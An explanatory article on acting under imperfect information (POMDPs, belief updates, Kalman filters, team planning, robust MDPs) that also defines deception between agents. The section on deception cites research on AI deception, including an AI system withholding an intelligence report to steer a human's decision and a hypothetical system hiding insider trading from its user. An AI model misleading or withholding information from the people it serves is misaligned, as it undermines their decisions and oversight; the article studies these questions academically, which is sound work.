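# Acting well on imperfect information, and why deception by other agents is a different problem

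## Imperfect knowledge and deception defined

Decision-making under imperfect information is the study of how an agent should act when it cannot see everything that affects the result. An agent is anything that takes in information and uses it to choose actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Statisticians, control engineers, economists and artificial intelligence researchers all study the subject because almost every real agent faces this problem. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) starts from the observation that agents in real environments, physical or virtual, rarely have complete information.

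An agent's information can be incomplete or wrong without anyone intending it, as when fog covers a camera, a thermometer drifts, or a map goes out of date. Other false information reaches the agent because someone wants it to. A clerk's typing error and a forger's alteration can put the same wrong figure on an invoice, but the forger chooses a figure expecting the accountant to accept it, and will choose another if the accountant changes the checks. Whether methods for handling unintended errors also work against deception depends on exactly how the two differ, so both need definitions.

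### State, observation, belief and policy

A simple example can define the terms. A traveller reaches a fork where both roads lead to the same town, but a landslide blocks exactly one of them. Each road has probability 1/2 of being blocked. Taking the open road scores +1, and taking the blocked road scores −1. The traveller cannot see the landslide from the fork but receives reports, each of which identifies one road as blocked.

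The *state* is everything about the world at a moment that matters for what happens next. At the fork, the state is which road the landslide blocks. An *observation* is whatever the agent receives about the state, from a sensor or from another agent, so each report is an observation. The agent's *belief* is its probability distribution over the possible states. With two states, a single number *b* is enough to describe the belief, where *b* is the probability that the left road is blocked. It starts at 1/2, and at that value both roads are worth 0 on average. A *policy* is a rule that maps observations, or the belief, to an action. "Take the road that the report does not name" is a policy, and so is "always go left".

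A single choice at a single fork leaves out memory, which longer problems need. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot that has to find its way round an office building. It sometimes overshoots a turn, and it sometimes takes a T-junction for an L-junction. Their model of its problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The model consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations, together with three functions:

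- the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- the observation function, which gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to;
- the reward function, which gives the expected payoff of each action in each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, however the agent came to be there.

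A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. To act differently in them, it needs a record of its past. The belief is a compressed form of that record. Once the agent has computed its belief correctly, nothing else in its history would improve its estimate of the present state. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with four cells in a row. The third cell is the goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look the same. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of those three and tries to move east, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west (at either end, a wall may keep it where it is). If it does not see the goal, it probably did not start in cell 2, because a move east from there would have reached the goal. This leaves 0.067 on cell 1, 0.3 on cell 2 and 0.3 on cell 4, and rescaling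 these to add up to 1 gives 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second try with the same result, the figures are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736, so the agent can infer from twice not seeing the goal that it is probably in cell 4.

It also keeps the whole distribution, not just the most likely cell. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.45 to each of two places may do better to look for a landmark before committing to one. If it kept only its best guess, it would have no sign that it was lost.

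### Four kinds of imperfect knowledge

Part of the state may be *unseen*. In the four-cell example, the agent's sensor works well, but three of the cells still look alike. The agent can only tell them apart by moving around, because a better sensor would not help.

Observations may be *noisy*, meaning that they contain errors from a process that has no aim and does not react to the agent. For example, a sensor on the hillside might report the wrong road as blocked one time in ten, regardless of which road the landslide blocks or what the traveller plans to do.

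Data may be *missing*, as when a report is due and none comes. A POMDP can handle this by treating "no report" as one more possible observation, whose meaning depends on why the report is missing. If the radio cuts out at random, silence carries no information about the roads. But if the radio mast stands beside the left road, a landslide there may have taken it down, so silence is evidence that the left road is the blocked one.

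Finally, the *model* of the world may be wrong or uncertain. The calculations so far took the probabilities as given, and Kaelbling and colleagues state that their planner starts from a complete and correct model of the world's behaviour and rewards. Suppose the hillside sensor errs four times in ten, but the traveller thinks it errs once in ten. The traveller can then calculate correctly and still end up far too confident. The usual response is to replace the single model with an *uncertainty set*, a collection of models that the agent treats as possible, and to look for a *robust policy*, one chosen for its worst-case result over that set.

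Deception can produce any of the four kinds of imperfection on this list, so it is not a fifth kind. Somebody who wants the traveller on the wrong road can hide part of the state, send a false report, jam a true one, or spend months building a false picture of how reliable a source is. To the traveller, each of these may look exactly like its innocent counterpart, although the imperfection comes from a different source.

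### What counts as deception

There is no universally accepted definition. A common one in philosophy, due to Thomas Carson, is that to deceive is intentionally to cause a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, turned this into something one can check mathematically. A structural causal game is a diagram of variables, with arrows for what influences what, in which some variables are agents' decisions and others are their payoffs. In such a game a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

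1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Both "intends" and "believes" are defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true, and would have acted differently if it had known φ was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for choosing as it did, meaning that it would have chosen something else if the effect had been guaranteed in advance.

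Their main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this before choosing whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In one equilibrium (a pair of policies that neither side can gain by changing alone), the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating because the target would attack.

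A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. Condition 1 holds because the signaller defends in order to prevent the attack. It would have retreated and collected 3 if the target had been certain to hold off anyway. Condition 2 holds because the target behaves as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had known the signaller was weak. Condition 3 holds because it requires only that the signaller not believe φ, not that it believe the opposite. The signaller defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not respond to its type, and by the behavioural test it has no belief about its type, even though it has observed that type.

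Philosophers call acting as though a proposition were certain *acceptance*, and usually distinguish it from belief. Ward and colleagues deliberately equate the two, both to avoid an argument over whether AI systems have minds that can hold beliefs or model those of others, and because acceptance is the relevant notion when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. The second reason seems right for the fork, where somebody who profits from a stranded traveller gains when the traveller drives off, however convinced the traveller is.

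This definition clashes with the POMDP sense of "belief". In that sense, the target's belief in the war game is a probability of 0.9 that the signaller is strong, which is exactly correct given what the target has seen. But the target acts on the proposition that the signaller is strong, which is false in the one case in ten when the signaller is weak. An agent can therefore be deceived even when its probabilities are correct, so it is safer to say that the target "accepts" a false proposition than that it "believes" one.

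Acceptance is also all-or-nothing, a limitation that Ward and colleagues acknowledge. Travellers with *b* = 0.51 and *b* = 0.99 both take the right-hand road, so the test treats them alike, even though a lie that raised someone's *b* from 0.51 to 0.99 would make them much harder to correct. Ward and colleagues also concede that behaviour may not reveal beliefs and intentions, which is a serious practical obstacle with language models. The test requires comparing what the agent did with what it would have done had it known the truth. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an experimenter who tries to change what a model believes can hardly tell whether the belief has changed or the model has started to play a role.

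### Borderline cases

The same 2023 paper gives the two clearest cases that the definition excludes. In the first, one submarine sends another the true location of a minefield, but static garbles the message. The receiver forms a false belief that the sender never intended, so this is *noise*. In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate sees an out ball as in and calls it in. The umpire intends the player to believe the call but also believes it, so condition 3 fails and this is *honest error*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that one can also say something false without lying in jokes, fiction and role play, so these are excluded too.

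A source whose statements have no purpose behind them is harder to classify. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips two coins. The first decides whether it will trade on insider information, and the second decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the system trades and does not admit it, which looks like a cover-up. Yet the two flips are independent, and nothing in the system selects the false report because of its effect on the user. Loading the coins to make this outcome more frequent would not change that. A transcript of a single run therefore cannot show whether a source is deceptive. It would help to compare how often the source makes false statements when they benefit it and when they don't.

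A *careless falsehood* can be deception or honest error, depending on the speaker's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the case of Michael, who has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. The bridge is dangerous. On the traditional definition, Michael has not deceived her, because he did not believe the bridge was unsafe. On Carson's definition he has, because he intentionally caused a false belief that he did not share. The definition by Ward and colleagues gives the same result as Carson's. Suppose a shopkeeper at the fork has no idea which road is blocked, but tells the traveller it is the left one so that he will take the right road past the shop. If the left road is open, the shopkeeper has deceived him. A bystander who gives the same answer just to end the conversation has no such aim,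 so his mistake counts as honest error. The fabrications of language models known as hallucinations are probably honest errors in most cases, and *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also distinguishes them from deception.

A warden can deceive by staying silent. If the traveller and the warden have agreed that the warden will call only when the left road is blocked, a warden who deliberately fails to call when it is blocked creates a false belief. Whether it is deception to intercept a report so that the traveller stays at *b* = 1/2 is more doubtful. Some philosophers count it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also sets out the objection that ignorance is not error. A person who does not know the capital of Estonia is in a different state from one who thinks it is Riga. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli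 (2022) gave an earlier account that left out intention and covered much more. In one of their games, an AI system that always wants to avoid a nuclear launch can withhold an intelligence report it has not read. When an incoming attack is less likely than not, the human will hold fire without the report, so the system withholds it, and the account classes this as an incentive to deceive. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli acknowledge that this breadth is a weakness as well as a strength. They suggest that a definition based on honesty (accurately signalling what one believes) would exclude the case, while one based on truthfulness (accurately signalling the facts) includes it.

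True statements can deceive too. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this *paltering*. A guide at the fork who says "I drove the left road this morning", knowing that the landslide came down at noon, is also paltering. Checking the guide's statement for accuracy would not protect the traveller, because the statement is true. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explicitly includes such misleading truths, along with strategic omission, in its version of the functional definition.

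Researchers also disagree about whether deception must succeed and whether it must be intended. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) borrows a definition from psychology that counts a deliberate attempt whether or not anyone falls for it, while Ward and colleagues require an actual false belief. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception without reference to intention, by whether a signal leads the receiver into false beliefs and into actions that benefit the system sending it. This avoids the difficulty of establishing what a language model intends, but a definition based only on effects has trouble excluding malfunctions, such as a broken sensor whose mistakes happen to enrich its owner. An agent deciding how to act needs to make that distinction because a malfunction will not adapt when the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues can make it without any claim about inner life,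 because they treat an effect as intended when it explains the system's choice.

### The claim to test

The traveller at the fork might get reports from two sources. One is the hillside sensor, which reports the wrong road with a fixed probability. The other is the owner of a tow truck, who knows which road is blocked, earns money whenever the traveller gets stuck, and can work out how the traveller responds to reports. Both send the same kind of message, and over a season they may be wrong equally often.

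A game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows how closely a deceptive signaller can resemble a faulty sensor. The target has to guess which of three values a variable has taken, and the signaller, who knows the value, reports one. In 90% of cases, the signaller does best by telling the truth. In the other 10%, it gains more if the target makes a particular wrong guess, so it lies. The target should keep following the reports, since they are right 90% of the time and a blind guess is right only a third of the time. The target can't distinguish the signaller from a sensor with a 10% error rate until the signaller benefits from lying more often.

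The claim is that methods built for noise do not in general protect against deception. Such methods rely on the statistics of the errors staying the same while the agent improves its policy, and the statistics of the tow-truck owner's errors can change. Some methods may work no matter who picks the errors. The claim would be undermined if the standard procedures for random error kept their guarantees against an opponent who makes the same number of errors but chooses where they fall.

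## Acting on noisy observations, alone and in a team

The hillside sensor is the easier of the traveller's two sources to use, because its errors follow a fixed rule. Suppose each report names the blocked road correctly with probability 0.8, whichever road is blocked, and errors in different reports are independent. The traveller starts at *b* = 1/2 and receives a report that the left road is blocked. The sensor sends that report with probability 0.8 if the landslide is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of the report in that state, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the left and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the right, so *b* rises to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Taking the right-hand road now has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0 for a guess before the report.

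With three reports, the traveller can follow the majority. All three are correct with probability 0.512 and exactly two are correct with probability 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time and the expected payoff is 0.896 − 0.104 = 0.792. If all three reports agree, which happens 52% of the time, the probability that they are right is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008), or about 98.5%. But if they split two to one, the opposing reports cancel and the probability that the majority is right is only 80%, the same as for a single report. The traveller's belief reflects this difference, which a bare majority vote discards. The difference matters when the traveller can do something other than drive, such as wait for a fourth report.

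### One cycle of a POMDP

Deciding whether to wait requires a model that includes time, such as the POMDP. In the notation of Kaelbling and colleagues, its transition function is *T*(s, a, s′), its observation function is *O*(s′, a, o) and its reward function is *R*(s, a), where s is the present state, a is the action, s′ is the state it leads to and o is the observation that follows. A discount factor slightly below 1 usually shrinks later rewards, so the total stays finite when the task has no end.

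In the standard example, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. There are two states (tiger left, tiger right) and three actions (open left, open right, listen). The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and the agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening either door ends the round and puts the tiger behind a random door, and what the agent hears at that moment gives no information about where the tiger is.

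Suppose the agent starts at 50–50, listens, and hears the tiger on the left. It then computes its new belief b′ from its old belief b:

b′(s′) = *O*(s′, a, o) × Σₛ *T*(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s is a prediction, made before using the observation, of the state the action has probably led to. The factor *O* then corrects the prediction by giving more weight to states in which this observation was likely. The divisor is the overall probability of the observation, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Leaving out the prediction gives wrong beliefs whenever the action can change the state. This mistake is easy to make, and Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their own algorithm omitted the step by accident.

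Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction leaves the belief unchanged, and the correction raises the probability of "tiger left" from 0.5 to 0.85. The agent chooses its action from this belief. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so listening again, with a reward of −1, is better. If the second sound also comes from the left, the probability rises to about 0.97 and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door rises to about 6.7. If it comes from the right, the probability returns to 0.5. For the version of the problem that continues indefinitely, Kaelbling and colleagues calculated that an agent starting from complete uncertainty should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. When they reduced the accuracy of listening to 0.65, the required lead rose to five.

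An agent that chooses actions this way is solving an ordinary, fully observable decision problem in which the state is the agent's belief. The reward for an action is its average reward over the states the agent thinks possible. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that this looks strange, since the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. But the agent can't gain from wishful thinking, because it must update its beliefs with the correct transition and observation functions, which makes them match how often each state really occurs. If either function is wrong, the beliefs no longer match those frequencies, and the agent can go on expecting rewards that it will not get.

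### When information is worth its cost

A POMDP treats actions that gather information like any others. Any action can change the world, bring an observation, or do both, and the planner values all the consequences on the same scale. This can lead to surprising plans. With two moves left in the tiger problem, listening first is at least as good as opening a door, even for an agent that is certain where the tiger is. Opening the safe door would earn 10 at once, but it would also reset the tiger's position, and the agent's best last move would then be to listen, at a loss of 1, for a total of 9. Listening first and opening afterwards also earns 9 if the agent is certain, and is the better plan if it has any doubt.

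On average, free information never hurts an agent that knows how its observations arise. If the traveller at the fork has to drive now, the best expected payoff at belief *b* is |2*b* − 1|, a V-shaped function that is 0 at *b* = 1/2 and rises in a straight line to 1 at either end. In longer problems, the expected value of each fixed plan is a straight line in *b*, and the agent takes the highest line at every point, so the best value also bends upward towards the ends. An observation, such as a report, moves the belief up or down but leaves it unchanged on average. Because the value curve bends upward, these movements can only raise the average value or leave it unchanged.

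It may also do no good. A second report at the fork has no value to a traveller who must drive immediately after it, because neither result gives the traveller a reason to switch roads. From *b* = 0.8, the second report either agrees with the first (probability 0.68) and raises *b* to 0.941, or disagrees and returns it to 0.5. Both points lie on the same arm of the V, so the average payoff remains 0.6.

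A second report can show whether a third is worth having. Suppose the traveller asks for a second report, drives if the first two agree, and asks for a third only if they don't. This plan always leads to the same road as a majority of three, so it earns the same 0.792 before costs, but it needs only 2.32 reports on average. Compared with driving after the first report, it gains 0.192 and uses an average of 1.32 extra reports, so it is worthwhile if a report costs less than about 0.145. A traveller who judged each report only by its effect on the next decision would stop after one and miss this gain, even if reports cost almost nothing.

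### The Kalman filter

The two-state examples need only one number for the belief. A position or speed can take infinitely many values, which usually makes Bayes' rule hard to compute exactly. The best-known exception is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It applies when the state changes linearly, the observation is a linear function of the state, and all random errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. A Gaussian belief then stays Gaussian after every update, so the agent has to store only its mean and variance, which measures the spread.

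Suppose a robot in a corridor estimates that it is 100 metres from the door, with variance 9. It drives forward 10 metres, and wheel slip adds a variance of 7. The prediction is therefore 110 metres with variance 16. Its range sensor, whose errors have variance 4, now reads 118. The filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading, by a fraction called the gain:

gain = predicted variance ÷ (predicted variance + sensor variance) = 16 ÷ (16 + 4) = 0.8

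The new estimate is 110 + 0.8 × 8 = 116.4 metres. The new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 16 = 3.2, which is smaller than the variance of either the prediction or the sensor alone. Tracking several quantities takes the same steps, but with vectors and matrices instead of single numbers.

The filter calculates the variance without using the reading. If the sensor had reported 500 metres, the filter would have moved its estimate to 422 metres with the same variance. This is harmless under the filter's assumptions, because such a reading almost never occurs, but attacks on state estimators can exploit it. Engineers often add a separate test that discards implausible readings.

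The filter also cannot represent every kind of uncertainty. For example, Kaelbling and colleagues' office robot might be almost sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A single Gaussian would centre that belief somewhere between the two floors.

### Why exact planning fails

Updating a belief is easier than planning, because a plan has to cover every sequence of observations the agent might receive, and the number of possible plans grows extremely fast with the number of steps. A complete plan for the tiger problem is a tree that names a first action, then a second action for each of the two possible sounds, and so on. There are 27 plans for two steps and about 14 million for four, and for ten steps the count has 489 digits. Most of these plans are useless, and exact methods save time by discarding them early. For example, only five of the 27 two-step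 plans are best for some belief. But no known method of discarding plans keeps the number small in every problem.

There is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm exists for finding an optimal policy. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that planning for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the agent cannot see the state directly. This problem is therefore at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the problem's size, and computer scientists generally expect the hardest of those to take exponential time. The paper also showed that, even after unlimited advance computation, an agent most likely cannot follow an optimal policy using only quick calculations and modest memory. If the number of steps has no limit, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches a given level of success.

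These are worst-case results, and practical planners use good approximations. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP, a planner that replaces both the exact belief and the complete tree with samples. It stores the belief as a collection of *particles*, each a possible state of the world. To choose an action, it repeatedly draws a particle at random and simulates what would happen from there, up to hundreds of thousands of times a second. A tree records the average result of each simulated history. In the simulations, POMCP favours actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, so the tree grows deepest where the choices look promising. After the agent acts and receives a real observation, POMCP keeps the simulated states that produced the same observation as the new belief.

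Silver and Veness used this method, POMCP, to play a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, in which the player cannot see the whole maze. Without game-specific knowledge, POMCP scored about 260, compared with 130 for simulation without a search tree. They also proved that the search converges to the best policy as the number of simulations grows, provided the belief it starts from is correct. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) gives a guarantee for planning when particles approximate the belief. The guarantee does not depend directly on the number of states, but it is highly sensitive to how many steps ahead the agent plans.

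Each update keeps the particles that fit the latest observation and copies them, so after many updates they may all descend from a few early guesses. If the truth was not among those guesses, later observations cannot bring it back. To counter this, POMCP alters some particles at random, for example by moving a ghost to another part of the maze.

*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, October 2026) offers a more thorough solution. It trains a neural network to compress the belief into a list of numbers and to generate fresh particles from that list at every update. Solinas and colleagues use an example with two cells to show why a simpler summary would not be enough. Under one belief, exactly one cell contains a hidden object. Under the other, either both do or neither does. Each cell has a 1/2 probability of being occupied under both beliefs, so the cell-by-cell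 averages are identical. Yet an action rewarded only when both cells are occupied never succeeds under the first belief and succeeds half the time under the second. The planner was competitive or leading on all six configurations tested, drawn from three standard problems including Pac-Man, while each of the four rival planners fell far behind on at least one. But it is given the correct transition and observation functions, and its belief network is trained against the true hidden state. The paper therefore improves computation with a known error process, which is a different task from discovering that process.

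### Policies with memory

An agent can also learn from experience how to turn its past observations into actions, without an explicit belief. The usual tool is a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each observation. Training adjusts the network to earn more reward, and the designer doesn't have to specify *T* or *O*. Researchers long considered this approach general but weak. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, found that much of the weakness came from implementation details. Their carefully tuned version learned faster and reached better final performance than earlier specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

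The memory can be simple. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical justification for networks that update their memory by a linear rule. The fork example partly shows why this can work. Each report naming the left road multiplies the odds on "left" by four, and each report naming the right road divides them by four. On a logarithmic scale, the belief is a running total that goes up or down by the same amount each time.

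However, a learned memory may not keep the right information. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) found that the value estimates of networks with memory can depend on parts of the past that are irrelevant to the task, and that this information then distorts later decisions. A correct belief cannot cause this problem, because histories that support the same conclusion about the state produce the same belief.

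Chattopadhayay and Halder make a similar complaint about language-model agents, which typically work from a growing transcript of what they have done and seen. Two transcripts that justify the same belief can lead such an agent to different actions because the wording differs. In their system, a separate program performs the Bayesian update and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities, not the transcript. They report that this improved the agent's reward, the accuracy of its probabilities and the consistency of its choices on the tiger problem and a simulated network attack. Their comparisons included a language model that tracked its uncertainty in words. The result is plausible but fairly modest, because their program starts with an exact model of each task. Once the language model has the correct probability that the tiger is on the left, it only has to find a simple threshold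 rule. Most tasks that people give to language-model agents don't come with a list of states or a table of error rates.

### Several agents with one goal

In a team, each member sees something different and has to act on it separately. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended the POMDP to this case. In their decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, the agents share one set of states and one reward function, but each agent has its own actions and receives its own observations. The next state and the reward depend on what all the agents do. A team policy consists of one local policy per agent, and each local policy can use only that agent's own observations. The policies can be planned centrally beforehand, but the agents have to carry them out separately.

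A version of the fork is a small problem of this kind. Two drivers each carry half of a machine, and each receives a single report from a separate sensor that is 80% accurate. The team scores +1 if both halves arrive and −1 otherwise. If the drivers cannot talk, their best strategy is for each to follow his own report. Both are right with probability 0.64, so the expected payoff is 0.28. If the first driver can radio his report to the second and both follow it, they succeed with probability 0.8 and the expected payoff is 0.6. The message helps because it makes the drivers' errors coincide, and in this task losing one half is as bad as losing both. It does not improve the choice of road, since two reports that are each 80% accurate support no better choice than one.

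Radio contact can be useful even when it is unreliable. If static reverses the message one time in ten, the second driver should still follow what he hears, and the payoff is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44. Sending such a message is worthwhile if the penalty for sending it is less than 0.16, the gain over silence. A message that arrives after the second driver has left adds nothing to the payoff.

Planning for a team whose members can't exchange messages is much harder than planning for one agent. A lone agent can replace its whole history with a belief, but a team member also has to consider what the others have seen and how they will respond. The members share no single belief that they can all act on. Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two or more agents is NEXP-complete, even when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. No algorithm can therefore solve all such problems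 in polynomial time. For the single-agent POMDP, this is strongly suspected but not proven. The best algorithms for teams probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Their proof uses a tiling puzzle to show where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles can fill a huge grid so that all neighbours match. In the team version, two agents each learn one randomly chosen position on the grid and must name a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. The team loses a point if the positions are the same but the tiles differ, or if the positions are adjacent and the tiles don't match. To be sure of never losing a point, the agents need to agree beforehand on a tile for every position, which means solving the entire puzzle. Because a few observations are enough to identify one position on an exponentially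 large grid, a very short problem description can require the agents to coordinate on exponentially many choices.

If the two agents could tell each other their positions, they would need only two compatible tiles. More generally, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that a channel making all observations public turns the team problem back into a single-agent POMDP, because everyone can then compute the same belief. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication could improve the team's performance but did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. The likely explanation for this apparent conflict is that communication removes the difficulty only when it is complete, immediate and free. Otherwise the agents must also decide what to say and when.

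In most models of teams, sending messages has some kind of drawback. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes a version of the Dec-POMDP that includes an alphabet of possible messages and a penalty for sending them. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) studies agents that use language models to plan physical tasks together. Sending a message takes time that the agent could have spent working, and the message arrives one step late. *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (2026) allows delays of varying length that the agents cannot observe.

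The choice of what to send can greatly change how many bits a message takes. For a search-and-rescue task, *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026) gives a figure of about 1,480 bits for a status report in English and 18 bits for a message containing only a survivor's location. Each agent in the paper compares a message's immediate value with the resources needed to send it, rather than trying to solve the full Dec-POMDP. This shortcut can miss messages whose value appears only later, like the second report at the fork.

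In all these models, the sender shares the receiver's reward. A driver who misreports the landslide strands his own half of the machine, so he has no reason to lie. The agents only have to allow for static, delay and the resources used to communicate.

### What the methods assume

All the results so far, from the 0.792 at the fork to the team models, rely on three assumptions about errors.

1. **The error process is known.** Someone has to supply the observation function, or the agent has to learn from experience that resembles the situations it will face later. Suppose the hillside sensor is really right only 60% of the time. Three reports that agree then justify a belief of about 77%, but a traveller who trusts the stated 80% accuracy will still compute 98.5%. Acting when error rates are unknown requires the methods of the next section.

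2. **The errors are independent enough to average out.** The majority of three beats a single report because the sensor rarely errs twice in three tries. If the second and third reports merely repeat the first, they always agree, and they are still right only 80% of the time. Partial dependence puts a limit on what more reports can achieve: if fog makes every report wrong on one day in twenty, no number of reports will make the majority right on more than 95% of days. A planner can allow for this by including the fog in the state, but only if it knows that fog matters.

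3. **The errors do not depend on the agent's policy or on what is at stake.** The observation function *O*(s′, a, o) has room for the state and for the action just taken. A sensor may therefore be worse in the rain, or worse when the robot drives fast, and the belief update will still be correct. There is no place in the function for what the agent intends to do with the observation. The sensor errs on two reports in ten whether the traveller follows it, ignores it or takes a vote, and whether the truck is empty or carries a year's earnings. This is why the planner can treat *O* as fixed while it searches for the best policy.

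## Acting when the model of the world is uncertain

Error rates are usually estimated from a limited record. Suppose the traveller looks up 25 old reports from the hillside sensor and finds that 20 were correct. The best estimate of its accuracy is 0.8, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.9. Suppose the traveller can also take a third route into town, a long detour that no landslide can reach and that always has a value of 0.3.

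If the sensor's accuracy is *q*, following its report has an average payoff of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. At the best estimate of *q*, this is 0.6, twice the payoff of the detour. At the bottom of the interval, it is only 0.2. A traveller who relies on the estimate therefore follows the report, while one who plans for the worst takes the detour. Both calculate correctly but use the interval differently. The detour is better only if the accuracy is below 0.65.

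### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process, or robust MDP, extends the cautious traveller's calculation to problems with many steps. The agent sees the state, unlike in a POMDP, but does not know the exact transition probabilities. The fork fits this model if "holding a report" counts as a state, from which following the report leads to the town with probability *q* and to the landslide otherwise. Researchers have studied such models since the 1970s. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) traces the first efficient methods to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

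The uncertainty set 𝒫 here consists of transition functions, often all those within some distance of an estimate. The *worst-case value* of a policy is the lowest expected total reward it earns under any function in 𝒫, and the planner looks for a policy with the highest worst-case value.

When the transition function *T* is known, planners use the Bellman equation, which Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, present as the basis of the standard algorithms. In terms of *v*(s), the best total reward obtainable from state s, it is:

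v(s) = maxₐ [ *R*(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ *T*(s, a, s′) v(s′) ]

Here γ is the discount factor. The planner starts from any guess for *v*, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the new guess, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so the guesses converge.

The robust version adds a minimum:

v(s) = max_π min_{T ∈ 𝒫} Σₐ π(a | s) [ *R*(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ *T*(s, a, s′) v(s′) ]

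For each way of choosing an action in state s, the planner finds the least favourable transition probabilities in the set, then picks the way with the best worst-case value. The values v(s′) on the right are already worst-case values, so choices at earlier steps also account for the worst case at later ones. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that repeated passes still converge at the same rate. The extra minimum need not add much computation. Ho and colleagues report that, for several common kinds of uncertainty set, their algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning.

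### Rectangularity

The robust equation takes a separate minimum at every state. This gives the right answer only if the worst transition probabilities at one state can occur together with the worst ones at every other state. A set of transition probabilities with this property is called *rectangular*, by analogy with a rectangle, whose coordinates x and y vary independently. In an *(s, a)-rectangular* set, the probabilities vary independently for each pair of state and action. In an *s-rectangular* set, they vary independently between states, but those for different actions in the same state may be linked.

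Real uncertainty often breaks this rule. Suppose the traveller drives out by the left road every morning and returns by the right road every evening. Before each trip, a new landslide blocks the left road with probability *p* and the right road otherwise. The traveller knows only that *p* stays the same all season and lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The average payoff is 1 − 2*p* for the morning trip and 2*p* − 1 for the evening trip, so the two add up to 0 whatever *p* is. A calculation that assumes rectangularity uses *p* = 0.7 for the morning and *p* = 0.3 for the evening, and gives a daily average of −0.8, which is impossible when *p* stays the same.

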